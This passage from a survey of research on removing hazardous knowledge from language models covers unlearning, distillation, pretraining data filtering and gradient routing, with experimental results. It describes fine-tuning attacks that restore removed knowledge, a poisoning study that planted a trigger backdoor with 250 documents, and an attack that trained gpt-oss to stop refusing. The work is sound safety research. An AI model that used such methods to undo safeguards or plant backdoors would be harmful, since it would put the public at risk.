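Each v_k is a dominant direction, and ⟨h, v_k⟩ is the component of the activation h along it. If h is (4, 1) and the dominant direction is (1, 0), P leaves (0, 1). Because the loss depends only on what remains, training changes the minor components rather than the dominant ones, and retraining reverses those changes slowly.

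MCU can be added to any method that works on activations. The three-part method that resisted Deeb and Roger's test combines MCU with two techniques from earlier work by Sondej and Yang, MLP Breaking and CIR. MLP Breaking trains each MLP so that its output on dangerous text points in a direction unrelated to its original output. CIR removes the dominant components from the gradient updates, while MCU removes them from the loss. The table gives accuracy on the held-out facts after retraining.

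| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no unlearning | 57.6% | 64.0% | 68.4% |
| MLP Breaking | 55.8% | 58.8% | 51.5% |
| MLP Breaking and CIR | 37.2% | 29.7% | 39.4% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and MCU | 31.6% | 26.4% | 30.9% |
| MLP Breaking, CIR and SAM | 28.5% | 31.4% | 36.9% |

Most of the improvement on the two WMDP subjects came from CIR. MCU alone did little, lowering recovery with MLP Breaking from 55.8% to 52.0% on cybersecurity and from 58.8% to 57.5% on biology. SAM did better than MCU on cybersecurity but worse on the other two subjects.

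Xiao and colleagues have better evidence for the idea behind MCU than for the size of its effect. They repeated the experiment but removed other directions from the loss, equal in number and chosen either at random or from further down the list of components. On cybersecurity, accuracy after retraining was about 37%, the same as without MCU. Removing the dominant directions, as MCU does, lowered it to 31.6%, which supports the claim that those directions are the ones that retraining recovers.

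They also tested an attack designed against their own defence. The attacker has the original model and fine-tunes the unlearned one to reproduce the original's activations on part of the forget set. After this attack, a model unlearned with gradient ascent scored 58.6% on cybersecurity, while one unlearned with the combined method scored only 28.7%. No real attacker would need this attack, since anyone with the original model already has the knowledge, but it is a useful test of how easily the unlearning can be reversed.

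The test sets are small. After filtering, Xiao and colleagues had 203 cybersecurity questions and 144 biology questions, and they held out a fifth of each, about 41 and 29. Differences of a few points between the best methods may therefore be due to chance. Xiao and colleagues also chose how many directions to remove partly based on accuracy after the retraining attack, although the cybersecurity results barely depended on this choice. They did not test whether quantisation or prompts designed to extract the knowledge could recover it. Because MCU is designed to slow relearning, a low score does not show that the facts are gone.

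### Distilling into new weights

The methods so far all try to adjust the weights that hold the knowledge. Distillation instead starts from new weights and trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers already use it to make smaller models that are cheaper to run. For each token of training text, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's probabilities and the student's. The student receives the teacher's outputs but not its weights. If the teacher has undergone unlearning, the student should therefore learn the teacher's behaviour but little of any knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights without appearing in its outputs.

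Lee and colleagues first showed why the new weights matter. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, treating Korean as the knowledge to remove, and trained an identical model on the English alone. A second test used 300-million-parameter models and aimed to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction. In each test, a model that had never seen the unwanted material served as the standard for perfect removal.

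They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs on both English and Korean text until the two behaved almost identically. This is a better result than any unlearning method could achieve in practice, because a real developer has no such model to copy. Yet when they fine-tuned the bilingual model on Korean, it relearned the language much faster than the English-only model learned it. A randomly initialized model trained to copy the same outputs learned Korean at about the same speed as the English-only model.

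Both students behaved alike before the attack, so the difference afterward must come from their starting weights. This is a serious problem for methods such as gradient ascent and NPO, which adjust an existing model until its outputs look right. Even if they corrected every output, the old knowledge could remain in the weights in a form that fine-tuning restores.

For a realistic version, Lee and colleagues used an unlearned model as the teacher. They tried gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, which trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability on the text to be forgotten. MaxEnt raised the loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, about what a model would get by guessing evenly among Gemma's 256,000 tokens, while the loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99. They then trained a new student on the original mix of English and Korean text, using the teacher's outputs as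 targets. The student saw a lot of Korean, but the teacher's outputs contained almost no information about what came next.

These tests used a fairly strong attacker. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned each model on the forget set for 500 steps, or about eight million tokens of Korean in the language test. They repeated this at ten learning rates and, at each point, recorded the best result for the attacker. The distilled students relearned much more slowly than models that had only undergone unlearning, and some relearned nearly as slowly as the model trained on filtered data.

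When unlearning worked less well on the teacher, the distilled student was also worse. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher had 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division, compared with 80% and 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher. The student distilled from the RMU model was more robust than its teacher, but it fell further short of the filtered model than the MaxEnt student did. Distillation can make unlearning last, but it does not improve how well the teacher separates wanted from unwanted knowledge.

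### Noising part of the weights

Training a new student costs about as much as training the original model, because Lee and colleagues gave the student the same number of updates. Their cheaper variant, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), damages the unlearned model instead of discarding it, then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α) θ_unlearned + α β N

where N is random noise of the kind used to start training a new model. The number α, between 0 and 1, controls how much of the old model to discard, and β controls the size of the noise. With α = 0.6, β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20, the new weight is 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. At α = 1 and β = 1, nothing of the old model remains, and the method is the same as training a new student.

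The undamaged unlearned model then acts as the teacher. Distillation continues until the damaged copy recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or until it has been through the training data once. Damaging the whole network is meant to destroy the hidden knowledge, and distillation is meant to restore only the abilities the teacher still shows.

More damage made the models more robust, but they also took more compute to repair. In the language test, robustness rose roughly in line with α, and even α = 0.2 helped. In the arithmetic test, robustness improved meaningfully only once α reached about 0.55. The size of the noise mattered much less, and shrinking the weights without adding noise also worked. At α = 0.6, UNDO withstood attacks of both 40 and 500 steps, while SAM and RepNoise lost much of their protection by the end of the 500-step attack.

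At its strongest setting, UNDO produced a model as robust as one trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. That figure excludes the computation used to train the original model, so UNDO saves computation only for developers who already have one. A developer who knows in advance which knowledge to exclude would use less by training once on filtered data. UNDO also requires less labelling, since Lee and colleagues needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data, whereas filtering requires a decision about every document.

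The results on dangerous knowledge are much weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, and tested it on WMDP against several kinds of fine-tuning. The model relearned the removed knowledge more slowly than it did after MaxEnt or RMU alone. But its MMLU score fell by about five percentage points, and other methods, including SAM and RepNoise, offered a similar balance between robustness and general ability.

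Lee and colleagues attribute this to a lack of computation. They could use only α = 0.25, because Gemma-2-2B did not recover from greater damage. Its MMLU score fell from 55% to 37% with α = 0.35, and to 25%, which is chance, with α = 0.6. Google trained Gemma-2-2B on two trillion tokens, while Lee and colleagues distilled on 300 million, or 0.015% of that. In the smaller tests, repairing a model at α = 0.6 took 20% to 35% of the original training data. The same share for Gemma-2-2B would be 400 to 700 billion tokens, well over a thousand times what they used.

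They expect AI companies to avoid this problem because the companies have the computing power and the original data. This is plausible, but the evidence for near-perfect robustness comes from models of at most 300 million parameters and from kinds of knowledge that are easy to tell apart. English and Korean share little vocabulary, while dangerous virology and ordinary biology share a great deal. The teacher model has to separate the two kinds of knowledge before distillation can help.

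Distillation is most attractive to a company that already plans to distil a large model into a smaller one for its customers. The company can run unlearning on the large model first, with little extra compute, and release a student in which the knowledge should be harder to restore. The original model would still contain the knowledge, so the company would have to protect its weights from theft.

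## Filtering the pretraining data

Distilling an unlearned model into new weights can approximate a model that never saw the dangerous text. A developer can train such a model directly by removing that text from the data before pretraining.

A model pretrained without the harmful data is the standard for removal because its weights never held the knowledge. An attack cannot recover it, so anyone who wants the knowledge in the model has to find training material and teach it. Removal alone cannot delay a fine-tuning attack by more than the time this takes.

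Real filters make mistakes, so a filtered model only approximates this standard. How close it comes depends on how well the developer can find dangerous documents among hundreds of millions of others.

### Keywords, classifier and threshold

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for hazardous biology in unusual detail. The filter has two stages, and the one that needs less compute runs first.

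The first stage is a blocklist of 6,178 terms. The language model Llama 3.3 70B extracted scientific terms from about 15,000 papers in the WMDP biology forget set, and O'Brien and colleagues kept a term only if those papers accounted for at least 40% of its occurrences. A document with two or more of the terms is suspect. Searching for words takes very little computation, and this step cleared 91.58% of the pretraining documents. The filter is crude, though, because the list includes words such as "bioinformatics" and "microcephaly".

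In the second stage, a classifier estimates the probability that each suspect document is hazardous, and the developer removes every document that scores above a threshold. O'Brien and colleagues mostly used a threshold of 0.0105, so they discarded even documents that the classifier gave only about a 1% chance of being hazardous. At a threshold of 0.5, the two stages together removed 0.94% of the pretraining documents, while the blocklist alone removed 8.42%. Building and running the pipeline took less than 1% as much computation as training the model.

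A filter's *recall* is the share of hazardous documents that it catches, and its *precision* is the share of the documents it catches that are hazardous. On a test set, the blocklist had 98% recall and 44% precision. Its precision on real pretraining data is probably much lower, because about 36% of the test documents were hazardous, a far larger share than on the web.

For a rough estimate, suppose that 1% of web documents are hazardous, which is close to the 0.94% that the stricter threshold flagged. Of every million documents, 10,000 would be hazardous, and with the same recall, the blocklist would catch about 9,820 of them and miss about 180. Since it removes 84,200 documents per million, about 74,400 of those would be harmless, and its precision would be about 12%. In the full pretraining set of 410 million documents, it would miss some 73,000 hazardous ones.

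### What the filtered models knew

O'Brien and colleagues pretrained several models of 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens with more scientific material. For both of the main filtered models, they filtered the web text with the blocklist alone. In the final stage, they used the blocklist alone for one model and added the classifier for the other. Adding the classifier let more harmless science through.

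The hazardous-knowledge scores come from the WMDP biology questions, after some cleaning. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, and three other models could answer 405 of the 1,273 correctly from the answer options alone. O'Brien and colleagues dropped those 405 from their multiple-choice test. Their second test did not show the model the options, and counted as its answer the option to which it assigned the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Random guessing scores 25% on both tests.

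| Model | Final-stage documents removed | Hazardous biology, options shown | Hazardous biology, options hidden | General ability, average of four tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0% | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist alone | 9.36% | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier in the final stage | 4.96% | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

Filtering brought the score down to about chance when the options were hidden. When they were shown, the filtered models kept about half of the unfiltered model's accuracy above chance. The remaining accuracy could come from knowledge that got past the filter, or the models may still have been able to guess from the options. General ability barely changed. The higher average in the last row comes almost entirely from one test, in which the model predicts the last word of a passage.

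The 46% score from choosing the longest answer also matters for the unlearning results, which mostly use 25% as the score of a model with no hazardous knowledge. Such a model could score well above 25% if it had learned how these tests are written.

### How well the ignorance lasts

O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned their models on the WMDP biology forget set. That set includes the question writers' sources, so this attack, unlike Deeb and Roger's retraining test, could teach a model the answers. The filtered models still resisted substantially throughout the attack, which ran for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues report that attackers can undo defences added after training within several hundred steps or fewer.

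Fine-tuning on harmless text from Wikipedia left the filtered models' scores unchanged, but it quickly weakened *circuit breaking*, a defence that trains a model to scramble its own activations when a dangerous subject comes up. Directly changing the filtered models' activations raised their scores when the answer options were visible but not when they were hidden, so O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this attack mainly improved the models' guessing. Filtering and circuit breaking together resisted more kinds of attack than filtering alone.

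O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps is not many, because anyone able to run 100 could run several thousand at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get than compute, and point out that the WMDP datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. They also fine-tuned models on 80,000 documents that their filter had flagged. The models learned less from these than from the same amount of text in the WMDP papers, so expert selection seems to help an attacker. But they do not know how much effort an attacker would need to collect data on real weapons.

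Filtering seems to work less well for toxic language than for specialist facts. Earlier studies found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that explaining a laboratory technique requires precise information, whereas being abusive or complying with a bad request requires only a style of response, which a model can learn almost anywhere.

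### Anthropic's experiment

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, report a similar experiment at Anthropic. They filtered out text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, then pretrained pairs of models, one on the filtered data and one on the same number of unfiltered examples. At their chosen threshold, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because accuracy above chance fell from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. Tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop.

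Filtering had a real but small effect, and the unfiltered model had little of the targeted knowledge to begin with. Chen and colleagues also did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

Chen and colleagues' comparison of classifiers shows how hard it is to choose a filter in advance. They tried six kinds on test documents written by language models, and the best was a large model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with written instructions about what counted as harmful. Running it on the whole dataset was too expensive, so they used it to recheck documents that a small fine-tuned classifier had flagged. This combined filter slightly increased the pretrained model's score on hazardous questions, while the small classifier alone reduced it. They think real web pages differ too much from the artificial test documents, and that a short set of instructions may not capture what makes a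 text harmful.

### Filtering single tokens

When a document contains one dangerous paragraph, deleting the document also removes its useful text, while keeping it leaves the paragraph in the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore filter individual tokens. They tried to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while keeping knowledge of biology.

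The researchers labeled tokens using a *sparse autoencoder*, which breaks a model's activations into many features, some of which respond to medical language. They then trained a small classifier that uses the text on both sides of each token, since "virus" can be a medical term or a computer security term depending on context. They tested two ways of using the labels. *Loss masking* keeps a medical token in the model's input but does not train the model to predict it. *Removal* also replaces the token with a placeholder, so it never appears in the input.

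Rathi and Radford trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The models filtered by token scored near chance on two medical exams. They lost a little ability in biology but had no detectable loss in more distant subjects.

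The filtered models also resisted fine-tuning better than a model unlearned with RMU. To catch up with the unfiltered model, the token-removal model needed 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model, but the document-filtering model needed only 1.5 times as much. O'Brien and colleagues found a much larger advantage for document filtering, although they studied a different subject and compared filtering with a different defence. For every method, attackers needed less fine-tuning relative to pretraining as models grew.

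A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject even when that subject was filtered out of its pretraining data. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The token-removal model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with document filtering refused health and ordinary questions at similar rates. Rathi and Radford think the token-removal model learned to tell familiar text from unfamiliar text, which is easier than telling harmful text from harmless text.

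### Filtering in released models

O'Brien and colleagues report that by 2025, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic had all publicly mentioned filtering harmful content from pretraining data. None gave precise details of what it removed, how much, or how it checked the result. "Harmful content" is a broad term, so these statements do not show that each company removes knowledge about weapons.

OpenAI has published the most relevant test, on its open-weight gpt-oss models. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) write that OpenAI removed hazardous biology text with filters built for GPT-4o and cut several biology datasets by about half. They then acted as an attacker with technical expertise, a budget of millions of dollars and OpenAI's own training methods. They rewarded the larger model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought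 its refusal rate close to 0% while largely preserving its general ability, and then trained it further on biology problems, giving it access to a web browser.

The attacked model did slightly better than OpenAI's o3 model on one of four internal biology tests and worse on the other three. On a set of outside tests, it matched o3 on average. OpenAI had placed o3 below its "High" risk level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that the attacked model did not reach that level either.

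Filtering probably doesn't deserve much of the credit. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which had similar general ability but whose biology data had not been cut in the same way. They expected o4-mini to do better on biology, but it did not. The comparison is rough because the two models also differ in other ways. But halving a dataset is a much weaker measure than trying to remove 98% of the hazardous documents, and a model can learn a subject from half the usual material.

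### Documents that slip through

If a filter always misses the same share of hazardous documents, the number it misses grows with the dataset. Larger models also learn more from each example, so Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) worry in *Beyond Data Filtering* that even a small amount of mislabelled text could teach a large model something dangerous. Rathi and Radford give the early example of GPT-2, which picked up some basic French from short French phrases in a few of its English training documents.

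The evidence that small numbers of documents can matter in large models comes mainly from work on *poisoning*, in which an attacker plants documents in the training data to change a model's behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens. They added documents designed to make the model produce gibberish whenever it saw a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 such documents were enough to cause this behaviour and 100 were not, even though the larger models trained on more clean data. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens.

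Souly and colleagues studied poisoning, and their poisoned documents all taught the same simple association. In contrast, 250 virology papers that the filter missed would each teach something different, and much of it would depend on background that the filter had removed. Still, the poisoning result shows that a fixed number of documents does not necessarily matter less as the dataset grows.

Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with scale, relative to an unfiltered model of the same size. Larger filtered models still got better at predicting medical text, but more slowly than unfiltered ones. They warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous subject from the few examples that remain. They also found that small increases from low rates of labelling error made filtering significantly less effective, and their best classifier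 mislabelled about 11% of tokens. A developer can compensate by lowering the classifier's threshold and discarding more text, but this somewhat weakens the model's other abilities.

O'Brien and colleagues' model scored near chance on one test even though, by the estimate above, tens of thousands of hazardous documents got past the filter. The danger from missed documents is therefore plausible but unproven at the sizes researchers have tested. Gradient routing is meant to reduce this danger by steering what the model learns from missed documents into parameters the developer can delete.

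### One training run for every version

Filtering also fixes the set of permitted subjects for each model. Anthropic gives the example of a vetted biosecurity laboratory that needs advanced virology. With filtering, the developer would have to pretrain one model for the laboratory and another for everyone else.

The number of models doubles with each subject the developer wants to control separately, because each version either includes the subject or does not. Four subjects give 2⁴ = 16 capability profiles, each of which needs its own training run. Training O'Brien and colleagues' model once took about 15,600 hours of computing on a high-end chip, so 16 runs would take about 250,000, and the leading models are far larger. Only the original developer can realistically do this. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of safety research, notes that data curation requires access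 to the training pipeline as well as a lot of computation.

A cheaper option is to train one filtered model and then teach a copy the missing subject for approved customers. Rathi and Radford consider this reasonably efficient for a developer, though still expensive for an attacker. It would avoid repeating all of pretraining, but the developer would still need more training and a separate set of weights for every combination of subjects.

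## Gradient routing: confining knowledge to chosen parameters

Gradient routing controls which parameters each document changes, but keeps every document in the training data, unlike a pretraining filter. The developer marks text on a dangerous subject, confines the updates from that text to a small part of the network, and deletes that part when training ends. Cloud and colleagues introduced the method in 2024, and Shilov and colleagues have since developed an improved version.

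### Weights on the backward pass

A training program computes gradients by *backpropagation*. It starts from the loss and works backwards through the network, one calculation at a time. If a number v inside the network feeds into several later numbers u, the gradient for v is the sum of what comes back through each of them:

∂L/∂v = Σ_u (∂L/∂u) · (∂u/∂v)

Gradient routing puts a weight on each of these paths:

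G(v) = Σ_u α(v, u, d) · G(u) · (∂u/∂v)

Here G is the routed gradient, d is the piece of training text, and α is the weight the developer chooses for the connection from v to u when the model trains on d. A weight of 1 leaves training unchanged, and a weight of 0 blocks the gradient through that connection. A negative weight reverses the gradient, which pushes the parameters behind that connection towards values that predict the text less well. Because α depends on d, the same connection can be open for a football report and closed for a virology paper.

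Gradient routing does not change the forward pass, so every part of the network still contributes to the prediction for every text, regardless of which parts are updated on that text.

The inventors implemented the weights with one line of code in each affected layer. It replaces an activation a with

mask × a + (1 − mask) × stop(a)

where stop(a) has the same value as a, but backpropagation treats it as a constant. Suppose a is 6 and the mask is 0.25. The line gives 1.5 + 4.5 = 6, so the prediction is the same as before. On the way back, only the first term passes a gradient, so a quarter of it gets through. A developer usually needs one set of masks for marked text and another for everything else, applied to a few layers, so the masking adds very little computation.

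Earlier methods also kept knowledge in compartments. SISA splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each, so deleting a document requires retraining only one model. DEMix gives each layer several MLPs, one for each subject area, and uses only the one that matches the text. In both, each compartment trains without the others. Gradient routing also separates the learning, but it lets all the compartments contribute to each prediction.

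### Expand, Route, Ablate

To remove knowledge, the inventors used a procedure they call Expand, Route, Ablate:

1. *Expand.* Add new components to the network, such as extra neurons in some of the MLP layers.
2. *Route.* On marked text, update the new components normally, but shrink or reverse the updates to the original neurons in the same layers. On all other text, update everything.
3. *Ablate.* After training, set the new components to zero.

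A short round of fine-tuning on harmless text then repairs some of the damage that the deletion causes.

The developer also has to decide what to mark and how strongly. In one experiment, the inventors of gradient routing trained a model on children's stories and tried to remove what it had learned from those about trees and forests (the forget set). They set each token's gradient weight according to how much more often it appeared in the forget set than in the other stories. "Tree" appeared only in the forget set, so it got a weight of −0.75 on the original neurons in the chosen layers. "Bird" was about four times as common in the forget set as elsewhere and got a weight of roughly 0.27. "Room" was more common elsewhere, so training on it updated the whole network as usual.

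### Absorption

Gradient routing's advantage over filtering is that it also seems to capture much of what the model learns from text that the labelling missed. A model with two parameters is enough to show why this might happen.

Suppose a model outputs (a + b)x, where b is the parameter set aside for the dangerous subject, and it should output 1 when x is 1. The loss is the squared error, (a + b − 1)², so the gradient for either parameter is 2(a + b − 1). With a learning rate of 0.25, each update moves a parameter by half the remaining error. Marked examples update only b, while unmarked ones update both.

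| Step | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First marked example | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second marked example | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Unmarked example | 0.125 | 0.875 | 1 |
| Delete b | 0.125 | 0 | 0.125 |

The unmarked example moved a by only 0.125, because b had already reduced the error to 0.25. Under filtering, which discards the marked examples, b would have stayed at 0 and the same example would have moved a by 0.5. Two more unmarked examples would take a to 0.75 and then 0.875 in the filtered model, but would change nothing in the routed model, because its output is already correct. Deleting b then removes seven-eighths of what the routed model learned.

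The inventors call this effect *absorption*. Routing a small amount of marked text creates features in the chosen region. Those features help predict related unmarked text, which leaves the rest of the network less error to learn from.

Absorption depends on the order of events. If the unmarked example came first, a and b would both move to 0.5, and deleting b would leave half the knowledge in a. Real training mixes marked and unmarked text, so the chosen region has to learn the subject sooner than the rest of the network does. It also has to be active when the model processes unmarked text. DEMix doesn't meet this second condition, because it sends unmarked text on the dangerous subject to the general MLP, which has to learn the subject by itself.

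### The first experiments

The clearest early sign of absorption came from a 20-layer model that the inventors trained so that the token "California" could update only one dimension of the residual stream in layers 6 to 18. The output tokens most closely aligned with that dimension were several forms of "California", followed by Oregon, Colorado, Texas and Florida, although none of the other states had been routed. When the inventors pushed the model's activations along that dimension, the model wrote about California and other states.

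Their main test of removal used the stories model, which had 28 million parameters and was trained on 400,000 stories. They labeled varying shares of the tree stories and treated the rest as harmless, to imitate a developer with incomplete labels. They measured how much the loss on tree stories rose after removal, and how much of that rise remained after fine-tuning on 64 tree stories.

Routing beat filtering whenever some tree stories were unmarked. *Gradient routing is better than pretraining filtering*, an online essay arguing for the method, reports that loss rose by about 0.5 with routing and 0.3 with filtering when half the tree stories were marked, and by about 0.25 and 0.15 when a quarter were. DEMix did worse than no removal unless every tree story was marked. To check that the routing was responsible, the method's inventors also trained a model with the extra neurons but no routing.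 Deleting those neurons had almost no effect.

When every tree story was marked, filtering resisted fine-tuning best. RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations, raised the loss most at first, but retraining undid most of the increase. Routing was about as robust as RMU after adjusting for routing's damage to general ability. Applying RMU to the routed model gave better protection than either method alone.

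That damage was considerable. Loss on ordinary stories rose in proportion to the amount of text the researchers routed, and their published samples are visibly worse. When asked to continue a story about a kind girl called Lily, the routed model wrote that she "saw a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

They then tried a more realistic subject, virology, in a model with 0.7 billion parameters. They trained it on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text, plus roughly half of the WMDP biology forget set so that it would learn some virology. They marked only 20 tokens, including "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine", and routed them to 80 neurons in each of the first eight layers.

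Deleting those neurons did severe, indiscriminate damage, raising loss by 1.69 on virology papers and 1.94 on general text. The typical probability of the correct token in general text fell to about a seventh of its previous value. The researchers repaired the model with 32 updates on general text, then fine-tuned it on two virology papers for 20 steps and recorded the lowest loss it reached on other virology papers. Compared with the model before deletion, loss was still 0.182 higher on virology and 0.032 higher on general text, so the typical probability of the correct token was about 17% lower on virology and 3% lower on general text. Leaving the 20 marked tokens out of the measurement barely changed the virology figure, so the model had not simply stopped using those words.

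A reader objected that this comparison favoured the method. The repair used many different passages of general text, while the virology retraining repeated the same two papers, which made the virology retraining a much weaker attempt at recovery. The researchers agreed and retrained the model on its original mix of data, which included some virology. Loss on general text returned almost to its old value, while loss on virology stayed about 0.1 higher. This small difference shows that routing 20 tokens had some effect on a whole subject, but it is far from showing that the model had lost its knowledge of virology.

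### Masking parameters instead of activations

Shilov and colleagues trace much of the damage to where the masks were applied. The original method masks the gradients of activations. This stops marked text from training the weights that feed a masked neuron, but it also stops the gradient from passing through that neuron to earlier layers, so every earlier parameter that does train gets a distorted update. The method also does not stop marked text from training the neuron's outgoing weights, which determine what it writes back into the stream, because their gradient depends on the neuron's activation and on the gradient from later layers, and neither is masked. Marked text can also still change all the layers that the developer has not masked.

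Selective Gradient Masking, a version of gradient routing, computes all the gradients normally. Just before the update, it sets the gradients from marked text to zero for every parameter outside the region reserved for the dangerous subject. Marked text therefore updates only that region, with the same gradients as in ordinary training. The region contains one of the 32 attention heads in each block and 64 MLP neurons, which were about 3% of the MLP neurons in the smaller experiments and under 2% in the largest.

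They also divide the training data into three parts, because a classifier is surer about some documents than about others:

| Training text | Prediction uses | Update changes |
|---|---|---|
| Confidently dangerous | The whole network | Only the reserved parameters |
| Uncertain, or not checked | The whole network | Everything |
| Confidently harmless | The network without the reserved parameters | Everything else |

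The last row addresses the problem that the virology experiment exposed. The model regularly trains without the parameters that the developer will later delete, so deleting them disrupts the model less. The whole network must process uncertain text, because absorption works only if the reserved parameters contribute to the prediction.

Shilov and colleagues first tried this on a model of 64 million parameters, which they trained on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. They varied the share of Spanish text left unmarked from none to all. At every share they tried, Selective Gradient Masking removed more Spanish than the original form of routing and did less harm to English.

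The comparison with filtering was closer. When 1% of the Spanish text went unmarked, the masked model predicted Spanish almost as badly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data, while a model trained with a filter that missed the same 1% was noticeably better at Spanish. But the masked model was worse at English, performing about as well as the filtered model did 80% of the way through training. Masking's advantage over filtering was largest when the labels covered 40% to 80% of the Spanish text, and it disappeared when they covered all of it.

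### How much leaks out

To measure absorption more directly, Shilov and colleagues asked how much the unmarked Spanish text still taught the rest of the network. They trained ordinary models on all the English stories and increasing amounts of Spanish, and recorded how well each predicted Spanish. This gave them a scale for converting a loss into an amount of reading. They then define

leakage = N_equivalent / N_unmarked

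where N_unmarked is the number of unmarked Spanish tokens the masked model trained on, and N_equivalent is the number that would bring an ordinary model to the same loss on Spanish. Under filtering, leakage is 1 by definition, since every token the filter misses teaches as much as it normally would.

With a fifth of the Spanish unmarked, the masked model trained on 144 million unmarked Spanish tokens. After deletion, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so the leakage was 965,000 / 144,000,000, or about 0.7%. Leakage in this model stayed between 0.5% and 2% until more than 40% of the Spanish was unmarked.

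Shilov and colleagues also measured leakage in models from 8 million to 64 million parameters, with training data in proportion. At every rate of missed text, leakage was lower in larger models, even though the reserved region was the same size in every model and so made up a smaller share of the larger ones. This suggests that routing would work better in large models.

This is a long extrapolation, though. The largest model in the series is a hundred times smaller than an open-weight model with 6.4 billion parameters, and English and Spanish are easy to tell apart because they share so few words. A filter like O'Brien and colleagues' would miss an estimated 73,000 hazardous documents. With leakage of 0.7%, the model would learn about as much from them as from 500 documents in normal training. If dangerous biology leaked at ten times the rate of Spanish, the figure would be about 5,000.

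Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption inside the network. They ran English and Spanish stories through a trained model without masks and measured the gradients relative to the size of the parameters they would change. Spanish text produced much larger relative gradients in the reserved parameters than English did, as absorption predicts. English produced only slightly larger ones than Spanish in the other parameters, even though the leakage results imply that those parameters learned little Spanish. Shilov and colleagues suspect that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size, but have not tested this.

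### Biology in Wikipedia

The most realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model and 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. The goal was to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Wikipedia's topic classifier gave each article one label, so the labeling errors were natural rather than added by hand. For example, an article on medicine or the environment may contain plenty of biology but have another label.

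Shilov and colleagues compared their method with two filters. The weak filter removed only the articles labelled as biology. The strict filter also removed those labelled as medicine, chemistry, or earth and environment. Both filtered models trained on the remaining text for as many steps as the others.

Raw losses are hard to compare because reducing a loss from 10 to 9 takes much less training than reducing it from 3 to 2. Shilov and colleagues therefore calculated how much less computation an ordinary model would need to reach each loss. A figure of 99% means that it would need 1% of the computation. They first corrected each model's output with one adjustable number per token, so that a model would not appear to lack knowledge merely because deletion had made a few words extremely improbable.

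| Subject of the test text | Selective Gradient Masking | Weak filter | Strict filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 99% | 95–96% | 95–96% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 38% | 7% | 67% |
| General subjects | 5% | −10% | −15% |

Masking removed slightly more biology than either filter and kept much more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. This is consistent with the biology inside medical articles going to the reserved parameters while the rest of the medicine stayed. On general subjects, only masking did worse than ordinary training. The filters' figures are negative because they did better than ordinary training, having used the same computation on less biology and more of everything else. Shilov and colleagues put the penalty for masking at 5% in one place and 6% in another, an unimportant difference, but neither figure includes the 10% to 15% that filtering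 gained.

Results were similar when the target was knowledge of the military and warfare. Shilov and colleagues also found that the high loss on biology was spread widely across tokens, rather than coming from a few words the model could not predict.

They then tried to teach the biology back by fine-tuning each model on equal parts biology and other text. Each step used about 260,000 tokens of biology text, and the test ended when the model predicted biology text as well as an ordinary model did.

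| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million |
| Weak filter | 325 | 85 million |
| Strict filter | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective Gradient Masking | 350 | 92 million |

The original training data contained about 137 million tokens of biology, so the masked model had to be retrained on the equivalent of two-thirds of it. The RMU model needed a tenth. This is the strongest evidence so far that routing removes most of the knowledge rather than just suppressing it.

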